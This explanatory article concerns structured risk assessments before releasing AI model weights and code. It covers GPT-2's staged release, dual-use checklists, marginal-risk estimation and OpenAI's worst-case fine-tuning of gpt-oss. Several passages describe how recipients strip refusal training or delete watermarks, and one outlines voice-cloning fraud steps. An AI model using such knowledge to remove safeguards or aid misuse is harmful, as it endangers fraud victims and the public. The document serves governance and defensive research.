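# Structured risk assessment and management plans for publishing AI models and code

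## What counts as publishing AI models and code, and why assess the risk first?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often post papers about them, upload their code and let anyone download the finished models. Under a proposed rule, whoever publishes an AI model or its code would first complete a standard risk assessment, and would also write a management plan if the assessment found enough risk. No single text sets out the whole rule. Companies and neighbouring sciences already follow parts of it, and other parts are only proposals. The public debate took shape in 2019, when the company OpenAI held back a language model because it feared misuse.

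### What a developer can hand over

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that it has learned from data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Releasing a model means making its weights, code or data available to people outside the group that made them. The group usually publishes a paper as well, and sometimes it publishes only the paper.

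| Item | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | A written account of the method and results | Check the reasoning; try to rebuild the model, given money, data and time |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run, study and alter the model without asking the developer again |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces output | Run the model, once the weights are to hand |
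| Training code | The program that turns data into weights | Train a similar model, or a changed one, on suitable hardware |
| Dataset | The examples the model learned from | Search them for bias or private material; train another model on them |

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the parts of a system by whether they mainly give access to the model, help people analyse its risks, or help people rebuild it. These groups overlap. For example, rebuilding exactly the same model requires its original training data, which an outsider looking for bias would also want.

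Many public models include only some of these items. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models with inference code but no training code, under a licence that restricts use. People tend to call such models "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 contributing experts, instead uses "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the code and data are public.

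A company that offers a chatbot on a website releases none of the five items, because the model runs on the company's computers. Gated access is a middle course in which the developer gives weights, code or data only to people it has checked or who have accepted its terms. Gating is a real barrier, but Solaiman considers it unreliable for anything downloadable, since an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague.

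### Why nobody can take weights back

Model weights can be copied like any other file. If a developer regrets a release, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers. But it doesn't remove copies already on private disks or other sites. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. A company can correct a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only post a new version and hope that people switch.

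A leak can also end the pause before a release sooner than the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

Publishing a model's weights removes some safeguards (measures that make harmful use harder) and lets recipients remove others. Some safeguards work only while the model runs on the company's servers: filters that screen requests and answers, limits on how much one account can ask for, and staff who watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A downloaded model comes without these because they were never part of the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights, above all the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The download includes these, but the recipient can undo them by training the model further. Bengio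 and colleagues add that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, so the concern is highly motivated abusers.

So a developer has much more control before a release than after it, which is the main argument for doing the assessment first.

### The terms, and where a rule could sit

Under the proposed rule, a risk assessment is a standard set of questions that the developer answers before release about whom the model could harm, how, and how likely and severe the harm would be. A management plan is a written commitment to specific measures that reduce or monitor the risks the assessment found, with named people and dates. The trigger is the condition in the assessment that makes the plan required.

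For example, a student who wants to publish code that sorts photographs of leaves might answer the questions in ten minutes and upload the code the same day. A team whose model can imitate a person's voice from a short recording might meet the trigger. It would then have to write down who will watch for fraud, for how long, and what they will do if they find it.

Somebody has to impose the requirement, and there are four obvious places for it.

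- **A publication venue.** A conference or journal could ask for the assessment with the manuscript, as part of peer review. That would miss a company that uploads weights and never submits a paper.
- **A funder or university.** Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, suggests that government contracts and research grants could depend on a thorough risk assessment. Universities already run review boards for research on human subjects, which look at a project before it starts.
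- **A hosting platform.** Sites that distribute models set terms of service and can remove what breaks them. They could ask for the assessment at upload, the last moment before strangers get the files.
- **Law.** A statute could require the assessment directly. Liability for harm would work indirectly, by giving developers a reason to do one. Law also reaches developers who depend on no venue, grant or platform, though only within its jurisdiction.

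### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent prose by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described it in a paper but published only a small version, with 117 million parameters, and the code for generating text from it. The company withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

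In May OpenAI settled on staged release, which means publishing in steps and pausing to look for harm before each wider step. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It also listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate the model, what public use it could observe, and how much demand there was for good uses. This comes close to a risk assessment, except that OpenAI chose the questions, answered them and judged the answers itself. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

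The pauses produced evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. Partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study extremism, showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies. The detector of machine-written text that OpenAI published in November was about 95% accurate, short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought in August a usable detector would probably need.

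OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and the last step up in size made little difference to readers: they gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. That second reason is weaker than it looks. Reasoning of this kind would let through any model whose predecessor was nearly as convincing, however far the whole series had climbed. (The version from May had scored 6.07.)

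Many critics objected to withholding GPT-2, for different reasons. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that it was either futile or a way to create hype. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites this charge as typical of how heated the debate became. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but saw some value in the precedent.

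The most useful criticism, Howard's (2019) *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of training the model again. OpenAI's previous model had needed 8 graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so 80 rented processors could train it in a month for around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for trial and error. On that estimate, withholding the model gave people a couple of months' warning. It also kept the model from small organisations but did little to stop a foreign government, which Howard thought the most likely serious abuser. Howard still did not want surprise releases to become normal, and ended undecided.

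The estimate proved roughly right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model, so being able to copy the model did not mean publishing it, at least for a few months. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, rebuilt the full model and planned to release it, but chose not to in order to help establish responsible habits. Crootof lists three other organisations that limited their own releases that year.

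The GPT-2 episode does not show whether the pauses prevented any harm. They may have, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. The second explanation fits OpenAI's view that misuse would become more likely as generated text improved. The company also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

### A drug-discovery company, 2022

Unlike OpenAI, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to search for medicines, had not looked for potential misuse until a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak about how others might abuse such tools. To prepare, its researchers set their software to look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, it had proposed a large number that it predicted to be highly toxic.

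Nobody made any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, rightly notes that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine, but left open whether the particular molecules would be toxic. The exercise is still a clear example of dual use, which means that something can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

For a rule about publication, the molecules matter less than the researchers' admission that they had not considered misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as writing, after decades of this work, that "the thought had never previously struck us". They said their training had not covered misuse, and that considering it "is not even required for machine learning research". They asked that applications to funders and review boards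 include impact statements, and that the public have access to such models through a hosted interface, with code and data available on request.

This is one company's experience, so it gives only limited support for requiring risk assessments before publication. It is good evidence that capable, well-meaning people can miss a serious misuse of their own tool until somebody asks about it. But the company was prompted by a pointed invitation from specialists in chemical and biological weapons, and a general form with a box marked "possible harms" might not have led it to notice the misuse.

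### Openness against irreversibility

There are strong arguments for openness, and some of them concern safety. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the world can study or adapt one only if someone publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of tuning a model for a minority language or for medical notes, and running it locally so that sensitive data stays on the user's own machine. More outsiders can also test an open model and find its flaws, although there is no guarantee that they will. Restricting access has dangers too, because it leaves decisions about a powerful technology to the few companies that can afford to build it.

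On the other side, Crootof points out that a developer can always publish later but can never unpublish. Crootof also warns that a strict precautionary rule would block nearly everything, because nobody can rule out every harm. Some companies that publish weights accept both points. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open-weight models as public goods and their release as irreversible, and commits the company to the most open option that the evidence supports.

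The stakes have risen since GPT-2. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They say developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open-weight models, including what a model can do after someone has removed its protections. One approach they discuss is to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. They also acknowledge that the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. If that is right, requiring a short assessment for every release and a management plan for only some makes more sense than requiring one heavy procedure for all.

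Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement to differing beliefs about how large the risks are on each side, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive, so it is less about values than it seems. The GPT-2 dispute fits this well. Howard fully expected malicious use and doubted only that withholding the weights would stop the people who mattered. OpenAI wanted the field to have practice before more dangerous systems arrived. Assessing a particular model can provide evidence about the first two beliefs, but not much about the third.

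It could, however, help address a suspicion that openness advocates have had since 2019, that "too dangerous to release" is sometimes a cover for "too valuable to share". Crootof answers that developers who withhold a model should still say what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons and criticise any that aren't credible.

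## What should the risk assessment ask?

Researchers have already published most of the questions a risk assessment needs, but in several separate instruments with narrower purposes. Combined, these questions make a form with eleven fields: the release and its recipients, intended and foreseeable uses, possible misusers, the route to harm, the people harmed, failures without malice, safeguards, benefits, remaining risk, evidence, and signatures. This form is an illustration, and no institution uses it.

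### The published instruments

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) offers a checklist of eight questions about dual use, the nearest thing to a form for ordinary researchers. The checklist grew out of the paper's survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 48 who finished the survey, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group (31.8%) said they did nothing to prevent misuse. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may do even less.

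Four other instruments cover parts of the problem in more depth. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes one risk per card, such as hate speech, so that teams with different models can reuse the card. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) provides a sheet on which safety researchers explain how their work affects existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) examines how likely bad actors are to use a system for a given malicious purpose. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) grades possible misusers of open-weight models by their abilities and resources.

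| Instrument | Written for | Length | What a release form would still need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use checklist, Kaffee and colleagues | NLP code, data and models | 8 yes-or-no questions | Misusers, likelihood, severity, accidents |
| Risk cards, Derczynski and colleagues | Language models in a particular use | 8 entries per card, one card per risk | Severity, safeguards, benefits |
| X-risk sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika | AI safety research | 15 questions, 8 of them tick-boxes | Release contents, misusers, safeguards |
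| PPOu, Goldstein and Sastry | General-purpose AI systems | 3 guiding questions, after a step that lists misuses | Accidents, safeguards, benefits |
| Threat-actor taxonomy, Zhang | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse | 6 attributes, divided into 29 tiers | Motive, and everything except the misuser |

Companies that build the largest models have much fuller guidance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers several of the missing subjects, including severity and the decision whether to proceed. It is more than 80 pages long, too much for a research group to work through at every upload. Kaffee and colleagues deliberately kept their checklist short, citing experience in medicine that simple checklists reduce human error the most.

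There is little evidence that anyone uses the five shorter instruments before a release. Their papers offer worked examples rather than trials. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers. Hendrycks later helped write the long guidance for companies, which Barrett and colleagues tested retrospectively on existing models. Derczynski and colleagues put a starter set of copyright-free cards on GitHub for others to extend. Zhang's taxonomy dates only from June 2026.

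Kaffee and colleagues wanted conferences to add their questions to existing ethics checklists. In 2024, the board of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for NLP research, asked each of its special interest groups for an overview of dual-use issues. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) sent the board's questions to one group's mailing list of 400 to 500 people. Only 23 answered, and two saw no point in the exercise. One wrote "I think this is a ridiculous question" and compared it to asking about the dangers of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

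The complaint is fair when a form only asks whether misuse is possible, because the answer is nearly always yes. It is weaker when the form asks who would misuse the release, how they would do it, and how much the release would help them.

### The release and its uses

The first field lists what the developer is releasing and who will get it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives a useful list of what might be released: a runnable system, source code, training data, trained models, a paper, and ideas for harmful uses. Its possible recipients range from the public to approved applicants and small communities of researchers who trust one another. It is better to list each item on its own line, since each lets a recipient do something different, although Kaffee and colleagues group code, data and models together as "scientific artefacts".

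The list should include ideas for harmful uses, because a completed risk assessment contains many of them. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn of an "attention hazard", in which research alerts people to a misuse they had not considered, such as voice cloning for phishing. Barrett and colleagues allow developers to leave sensitive details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. The form would therefore need a public version and a fuller private one.

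The checklist includes the question "Did you explicitly outline the intended use of scientific artefacts you create?" A team can answer yes without describing that use, so the form should ask for the outline itself. It should also cover uses the developer does not intend. Barrett and colleagues ask for all "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses".

The checklist explicitly lists surveillance, military use, oppression and manipulation as misuses. Survey respondents had also named crime, but Kaffee and colleagues dropped it as too broad and already covered by the other questions. Leaving it out is a serious gap for some technologies, such as voice cloning. A thief who uses a cloned voice to impersonate a pensioner's grandchild on the phone is manipulating someone, but the checklist's examples of manipulation are disinformation and polarisation, so a team could easily answer the manipulation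 question without thinking of fraud.

A blank box would have the opposite problem, since it gives the team nothing to start from. Goldstein and Sastry suggest five ways to fill it: ask experts, study past incidents, search lists of known risks, look at what worries policymakers, and work through how an attacker might proceed. For known risks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues maintain a public database, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), of more than 1,700 risks by Zhang's count. For past incidents, *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) collects 35 involving synthetic voices from 2019 to 2023. A team would probably find more in an hour with either source than in an hour of thinking unaided.

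### Misusers and the route to harm

Whether a release makes any difference to a misuser depends on their skill and money. Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many described attackers loosely or not at all. Some wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms. The company Magic was an exception. It specified a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Two assessments that assume different attackers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and readers won't know why unless both describe the attacker.

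Zhang's six attributes are skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. One example profile is a criminal group of five people with $50,000 to $1 million, good tools, little knowledge of their target, and a week at most. For that group, Zhang suggests testing whether a model speeds up research on the target. A graduate microbiologist working alone with months to spare mostly needs help with planning, so that profile requires a different test.

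The money bands are based largely on the costs of terrorist plots and cybercrime, so other fields should treat them as a rough guide. The taxonomy also leaves out motive, which the form should include because Hutiri and colleagues found that motives help determine which harms occur. A fraudster and a vindictive former partner might have the same skills and budget but choose different victims and stop for different reasons.

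The next field describes how harm would happen, as the entry "Actions required for harm" does on risk cards. On the card for prompt extraction, in which a chatbot reveals its private instructions, an outsider has to obtain the instructions, recognise that they are real, and act on them. If any step fails, the harm does not happen. Writing out the steps helps the developer see where an obstacle could go and recognise far-fetched scenarios.

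Ovadya and Whittlestone work through a similar sequence for voice cloning. Misusers must know about the tool and believe it will help, be able to put it to work, and benefit enough from it to keep using it. One of their questions is "Can new capabilities be slotted into existing organizational processes or technical systems?" Telephone scammers already have callers and scripts, so they can add a cloned voice without changing how they work. The risk also depends on outside conditions. For example, when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, a caller in the United States could easily fake a number to appear to be a relative.

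Goldstein and Sastry add three questions about each misuse, where X is the system and Y is the misuse: "can X be used to do Y at all?", "how well does X do Y?" and "do actors use X to do Y in practice?" Answering them requires testing and investigation, and a developer can usually answer the third only for earlier systems.

### The people harmed

Risk cards pair each harm with the people who suffer it. Derczynski and colleagues list five groups (model providers, developers, readers, publishers and outsiders whom the text describes) and six kinds of harm, such as legal harm and unfair loss of opportunity. The pairing is useful, but the fixed list of harms is less useful because their own completed cards include psychological harm to readers and financial harm to developers, which are not on the list. A release form would work better if it asked for a description of the harm in plain words.

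The cards also have no place to record how severe a harm is or whether it can be reversed. Hutiri and colleagues point to an OECD incident classification that records both. Recording reversibility would, for example, distinguish a stolen payment that a bank may refund from a death.

Developers can easily overlook people who never use the system. In swatting attacks, someone uses a synthetic voice to report an invented emergency, and armed police burst into a family's home. The family neither used the speech generator nor had their voices imitated by it. The police, who were themselves deceived, do the immediate damage. Hutiri and colleagues therefore sort people into four groups by their relation to the system: those it imitates, those who interact with it, those who suffer from its use, and those it excludes. A team that considers all four groups is much less likely to miss people like this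 family.

One reason to have a separate field for failures without malice is that a system can exclude people unintentionally. Kaffee and colleagues deliberately left accidental harm, such as translation software reproducing gender bias, out of their definition of dual use. Van Miltenburg cites their definition but prefers an older, broader one that includes unintended consequences. Respondents to van Miltenburg's survey named several such consequences, including too much trust in faulty text and further neglect of minority languages.

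A narrow definition makes sense for a checklist about misuse, but a release form has to cover both deliberate and unintended harm, because people can be injured even when the developer means well. In *Ethics Whitepaper*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) recommend ethics sheets, which are sets of questions to answer before an AI project starts, such as "Why should we automate this task?" They also recommend involving affected people from the beginning. The risk field on a release form could ask what would go wrong if every user meant well.

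### Safeguards, benefits and remaining risk

The checklist's question about prevention is whether researchers used available resources to limit "the misuse of your research". A team could truthfully say yes after one meeting with a university lawyer. Ovadya and Whittlestone more usefully ask "How difficult is it to modify or use a system" for malicious purposes. Their example is a voice-cloning product that requires consent or adds a watermark, a hidden signal that marks speech as synthetic.

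The form should ask where each safeguard is (on a server, in the code or in the weights) and how much work it would take to remove. For example, Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases so that they could not simply upload a stranger's recording, but a programmer with the source code could remove that check.

The form should also have a field for benefits, or it will collect only reasons to withhold. The x-risk sheet includes a question about "a future scenario in which this research direction could be highly beneficial" and a devil's-advocate question about how the same work might make matters worse. Both are worth copying. In their sample sheet on adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the method reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. For a release, the form should also include a question about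 how much of the benefit a narrower release would preserve. If hospitals are the main beneficiaries, giving the weights only to them might achieve most of the good.

None of the five shorter instruments includes a question about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Barrett and colleagues come closer, because they want developers to set limits on the risk they will accept and check those limits when deciding whether to go ahead. Developers should also state whether their answer covers the model's whole risk or only its marginal risk.

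### Evidence and signatures

The assessment should ask what evidence supports each answer, because a confident answer may rest on a careful experiment or on a hunch. The x-risk sheet has a tick-box for fragile results and ends with a question about which "clarifications or uncertainties" deserve a mention. Derczynski and colleagues want each risk to have a credible citation or a clear scenario behind it, and they want testers to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. The stages of PPOu could also serve as labels for evidence. They would show whether somebody has produced the misuse once, measured how well it works, or seen it happen outside the laboratory, and a blank would mark a stage that nobody has investigated.

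The checklist's final field records whether the work was "reviewed for dual use and approved by your institution's ethics board". Kaffee and colleagues themselves say that such boards rarely consider effects on society, so a yes may mean little. Derczynski and colleagues see an unavoidable conflict of interest when an organisation assesses its own model. Standard procedures and openness about them reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Goldstein and Sastry add that staff may play down risks if they believe their company wants to release the model.

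A useful signature field would record each assessor's name, connection to the project, any disagreement, and the date. Disagreement is especially worth recording because a single agreed text could hide the only expert objection.

### Extra questions for code

The checklist treats code like any other artefact, but code raises three questions of its own.

The developer should ask whether the code can run without the weights. Inference code cannot, but they also have to consider what other people have published. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that each look harmless become dangerous together. For example, if inference code fits someone else's public weights, people can combine them into a working system as soon as the code is released.

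The assessment should ask how much work a release would save someone who wants to misuse it. Ovadya and Whittlestone ask whether that person would need a machine-learning specialist, a programmer, or no technical help. They give two cases that suggest it matters whether a technique has been made into an easy-to-use product. Face2Face's developers did not share the code for their technique, which changes a person's expressions in live video, and three years later nobody had made such a product from it. Realistic synthetic faces had been possible for well over a year before websites offered them to anyone at a click. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and demand for the two technologies may have differed. A developer assessing a release can still give a concrete answer, such as how many weeks a competent programmer would need to reproduce the work from the paper alone.

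The risk assessment should ask whether the model or code automates a harmful step. Even a minor script that collects data or sends output somewhere may do this, so the assessor has to look through the whole repository. The developer should also ask how small a change would make harmless code harmful. In 2022, drug-discovery researchers generated toxic molecules by having existing software seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

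### An invented example: a voice-cloning model

In this invented case, four researchers in a university speech group have built a model that can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. They made it for people who are losing their voices to illness. It works in English and in two smaller languages that no earlier public model handles well, and it runs on a good gaming computer. The group wants to publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the dataset. The dataset holds recordings of 2,000 volunteers, who agreed to research use.

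| Field | The group's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Release and recipients | Weights, training and inference code, 900 hours of recordings; anyone may download them |
| Uses | Intended: replacement voices for patients, dubbing. Foreseeable: telephone fraud, fake political statements, harassment, false emergency calls |
| Misusers | Fraud group of five: can run its own models, has $1,000 to $50,000 and a week, wants money. Lone harasser: no technical skill, under $1,000, acts within a day out of spite; needs someone else to build an app first |
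| Route to harm | Take a clip from social media, generate a plea for money, call a relative from a faked number, collect payment before the relative checks |
| People harmed | Relatives: lost savings, sometimes recoverable. Imitated speakers: lost trust, slow to repair. Targets of false emergency calls: injury or death. Volunteers: anyone can clone their voices, permanently |
| Failures without malice | A patient's device misreads a medicine dose; speakers with strong accents get poor copies |
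| Safeguards | Inference code adds a watermark, which a programmer can delete in minutes. The licence forbids impersonation but cannot prevent it. The weights contain no safeguard |
| Benefits | Patients in the two smaller languages get a replacement voice for the first time; other researchers can check the work. Clinics could receive the model privately |
| Remaining risk | Small addition in English, where similar tools exist; larger in the two smaller languages |
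| Evidence | Plausibility: group members cloned one another. Performance: no test over a telephone line. Observed use: reports of fraud with other models. Confidence: low |
| Code: runs without the weights? | Inference code does not. Training code can make a new model from any large speech collection |
| Code: work saved | About three months for a competent programmer |
| Code: automates a harmful step? | Yes. One script finds a chosen speaker in an online video and cuts out a clean clip |
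| Signed | Head of the group; an outside fraud investigator, who thinks the risk in English is understated. Both dated |

A group could easily publish the clip-cutting script without considering its risks. The researchers wrote it to avoid tedious work on the dataset, but it also performs the first step of the fraud. An assessment of the model alone would have missed the script because it has nothing to do with how well the model clones voices.

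The volunteers are easy to miss for a different reason. Speech datasets existed long before good voice cloning, when agreeing to research use carried fairly little risk. If the group publishes the recordings with this model, people could use them together to imitate any of the 2,000 voices. The harm comes from the combination, so the group would not find it by assessing the dataset and the weights separately.

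The answer about the two smaller languages is the hardest to act on. Patients who speak them have the most to gain from the release because no comparable public model exists for those languages, but for the same reason it would help fraudsters more there than in English. Better safeguards might ease this conflict, but someone can remove the only technical one here by editing the code.

The checklist from Kaffee and colleagues would have caught some of this. The group would have answered yes to the question about manipulation and no to the one about ethics board approval, which might have been enough to make it stop and think. But it could have answered all eight questions without mentioning the script, the volunteers or the smaller languages. The longer form covers all three and takes perhaps an afternoon to complete. Even after completing it, the group does not know how large the risk is,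 because it has not tried the model over a telephone line and its comparison with existing tools is still a guess.

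## How can the risk be estimated before release?

To judge how dangerous its voice-cloning model is, the speech group in the invented example needs to find out how much the model adds to what fraudsters can already do, and how well it works for someone determined to misuse it. Researchers have developed methods to assess both, mainly for large language models, but these methods are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out.

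### What the release adds

Marginal risk is the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. Suppose fraudsters already make 1,000 calls a year in English with cloned voices, and 50 succeed. The group's model is slightly better than existing tools, so the number of successful calls rises to 55. In one of the smaller languages, the fraudsters have only poor tools, make 100 calls and succeed once. Because the new model is better, they make 300 calls, of which 15 succeed. The release therefore adds 5 frauds in English and 14 in the smaller language, even though English still has far more fraud in total. A test of the model could at best show how often a call succeeds, because the fraudsters decide how many calls to make.

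*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from computer security. An assessor goes through the steps separately for each misuse. The paper also reports how many of seven earlier studies completed each step.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Studies that clearly completed it, of 7 |
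| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | 6 |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | 1 |
| Existing defences | How well filters, laws and platforms already limit it | 1 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given that risk and those defences | 1 |
| Ease of defence | How far new or better defences could offset the addition | 1 |
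| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the estimate takes for granted | 3 |

Most of the studies described a threat clearly but left out the comparison. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. The study of disinformation, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not consider the cost of spreading propaganda through accounts that platforms don't shut down, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper on synthetic media, the source of several questions on the release form, clearly completed two of the six steps.

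Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed all six. Its researchers had measured the starting point, finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums they analysed was photorealistic and computer-generated. They had also traced most of the generated images to one family of open models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. They looked at only one study for each misuse, and some of those studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. Still, the scores show how little evidence there was in early 2024 for confident claims that open models had made these harms worse.

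Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases and reached opposite results. In the first, sexual images made of people without their consent, they concluded that open image generators added considerable risk. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques, but somebody can adapt an open generator to a particular person, and unskilled users can then run it on a laptop. In the second, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

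Later events have weakened the second judgement. Zhang notes that Anthropic has since restricted access to its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. Assessments in biology have shifted in a similar way. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people seeking information for a biological attack no significant advantage over the internet. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore include its date and the models and tools compared.

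The estimated risk can also depend on what the model is compared with. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but almost none compared with a closed model whose safeguards people can bypass. Even a good estimate does not settle whether to release the model, because the six steps leave out the benefits of openness and unforeseen misuse.

### Small increases that add up

Several releases can each add little risk but together add a lot, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rise is about 63%, although no assessor had to approve more than 5%. OpenAI's argument that the full GPT-2 was hardly more convincing than the version already public had the same weakness, because it compared the model only with the previous release.

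The remedy in the 2025 report is to set a tolerable level of risk first and hold it constant, so that each release counts against a fixed limit. This is sound, but it requires estimating the total risk, which is often harder than comparing two models. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues find that even marginal risk is hard to estimate.

Researchers often defend a publication on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds little to existing work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) want them to disregard both arguments and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

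The chance that rivals will soon release similar models is a poor reason to lower a risk estimate. If three laboratories each release a dangerous model because they expect the other two to do so, all three models become public and nobody has judged whether any of them should. The argument that a similar model is already public is harder to dismiss, because withholding a near-copy protects hardly anyone. A reasonable compromise is for the assessment to take into account what is already public, ignore what rivals might publish, and report both the total risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds.

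### Testing the worst case

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested the version they intend to release, often by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. But recipients can modify that version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends judging a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get from it.

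This standard can make sense even for a model whose likely misusers have little skill because, as Tse and colleagues point out, those misusers don't need to modify the model themselves. One professional team can modify it and publish the result for anyone to download.

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its open-weight language model released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made private versions of the larger gpt-oss model that would not refuse requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

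They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

| Compared with | Modified gpt-oss in biology | Modified gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
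| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on average in four outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by small margins; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 in the outside tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

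Testing only the released model can miss capabilities that appear in the modified version. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Modification made much less difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it had hints. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. These results are from August 2025, and later models are much more capable.

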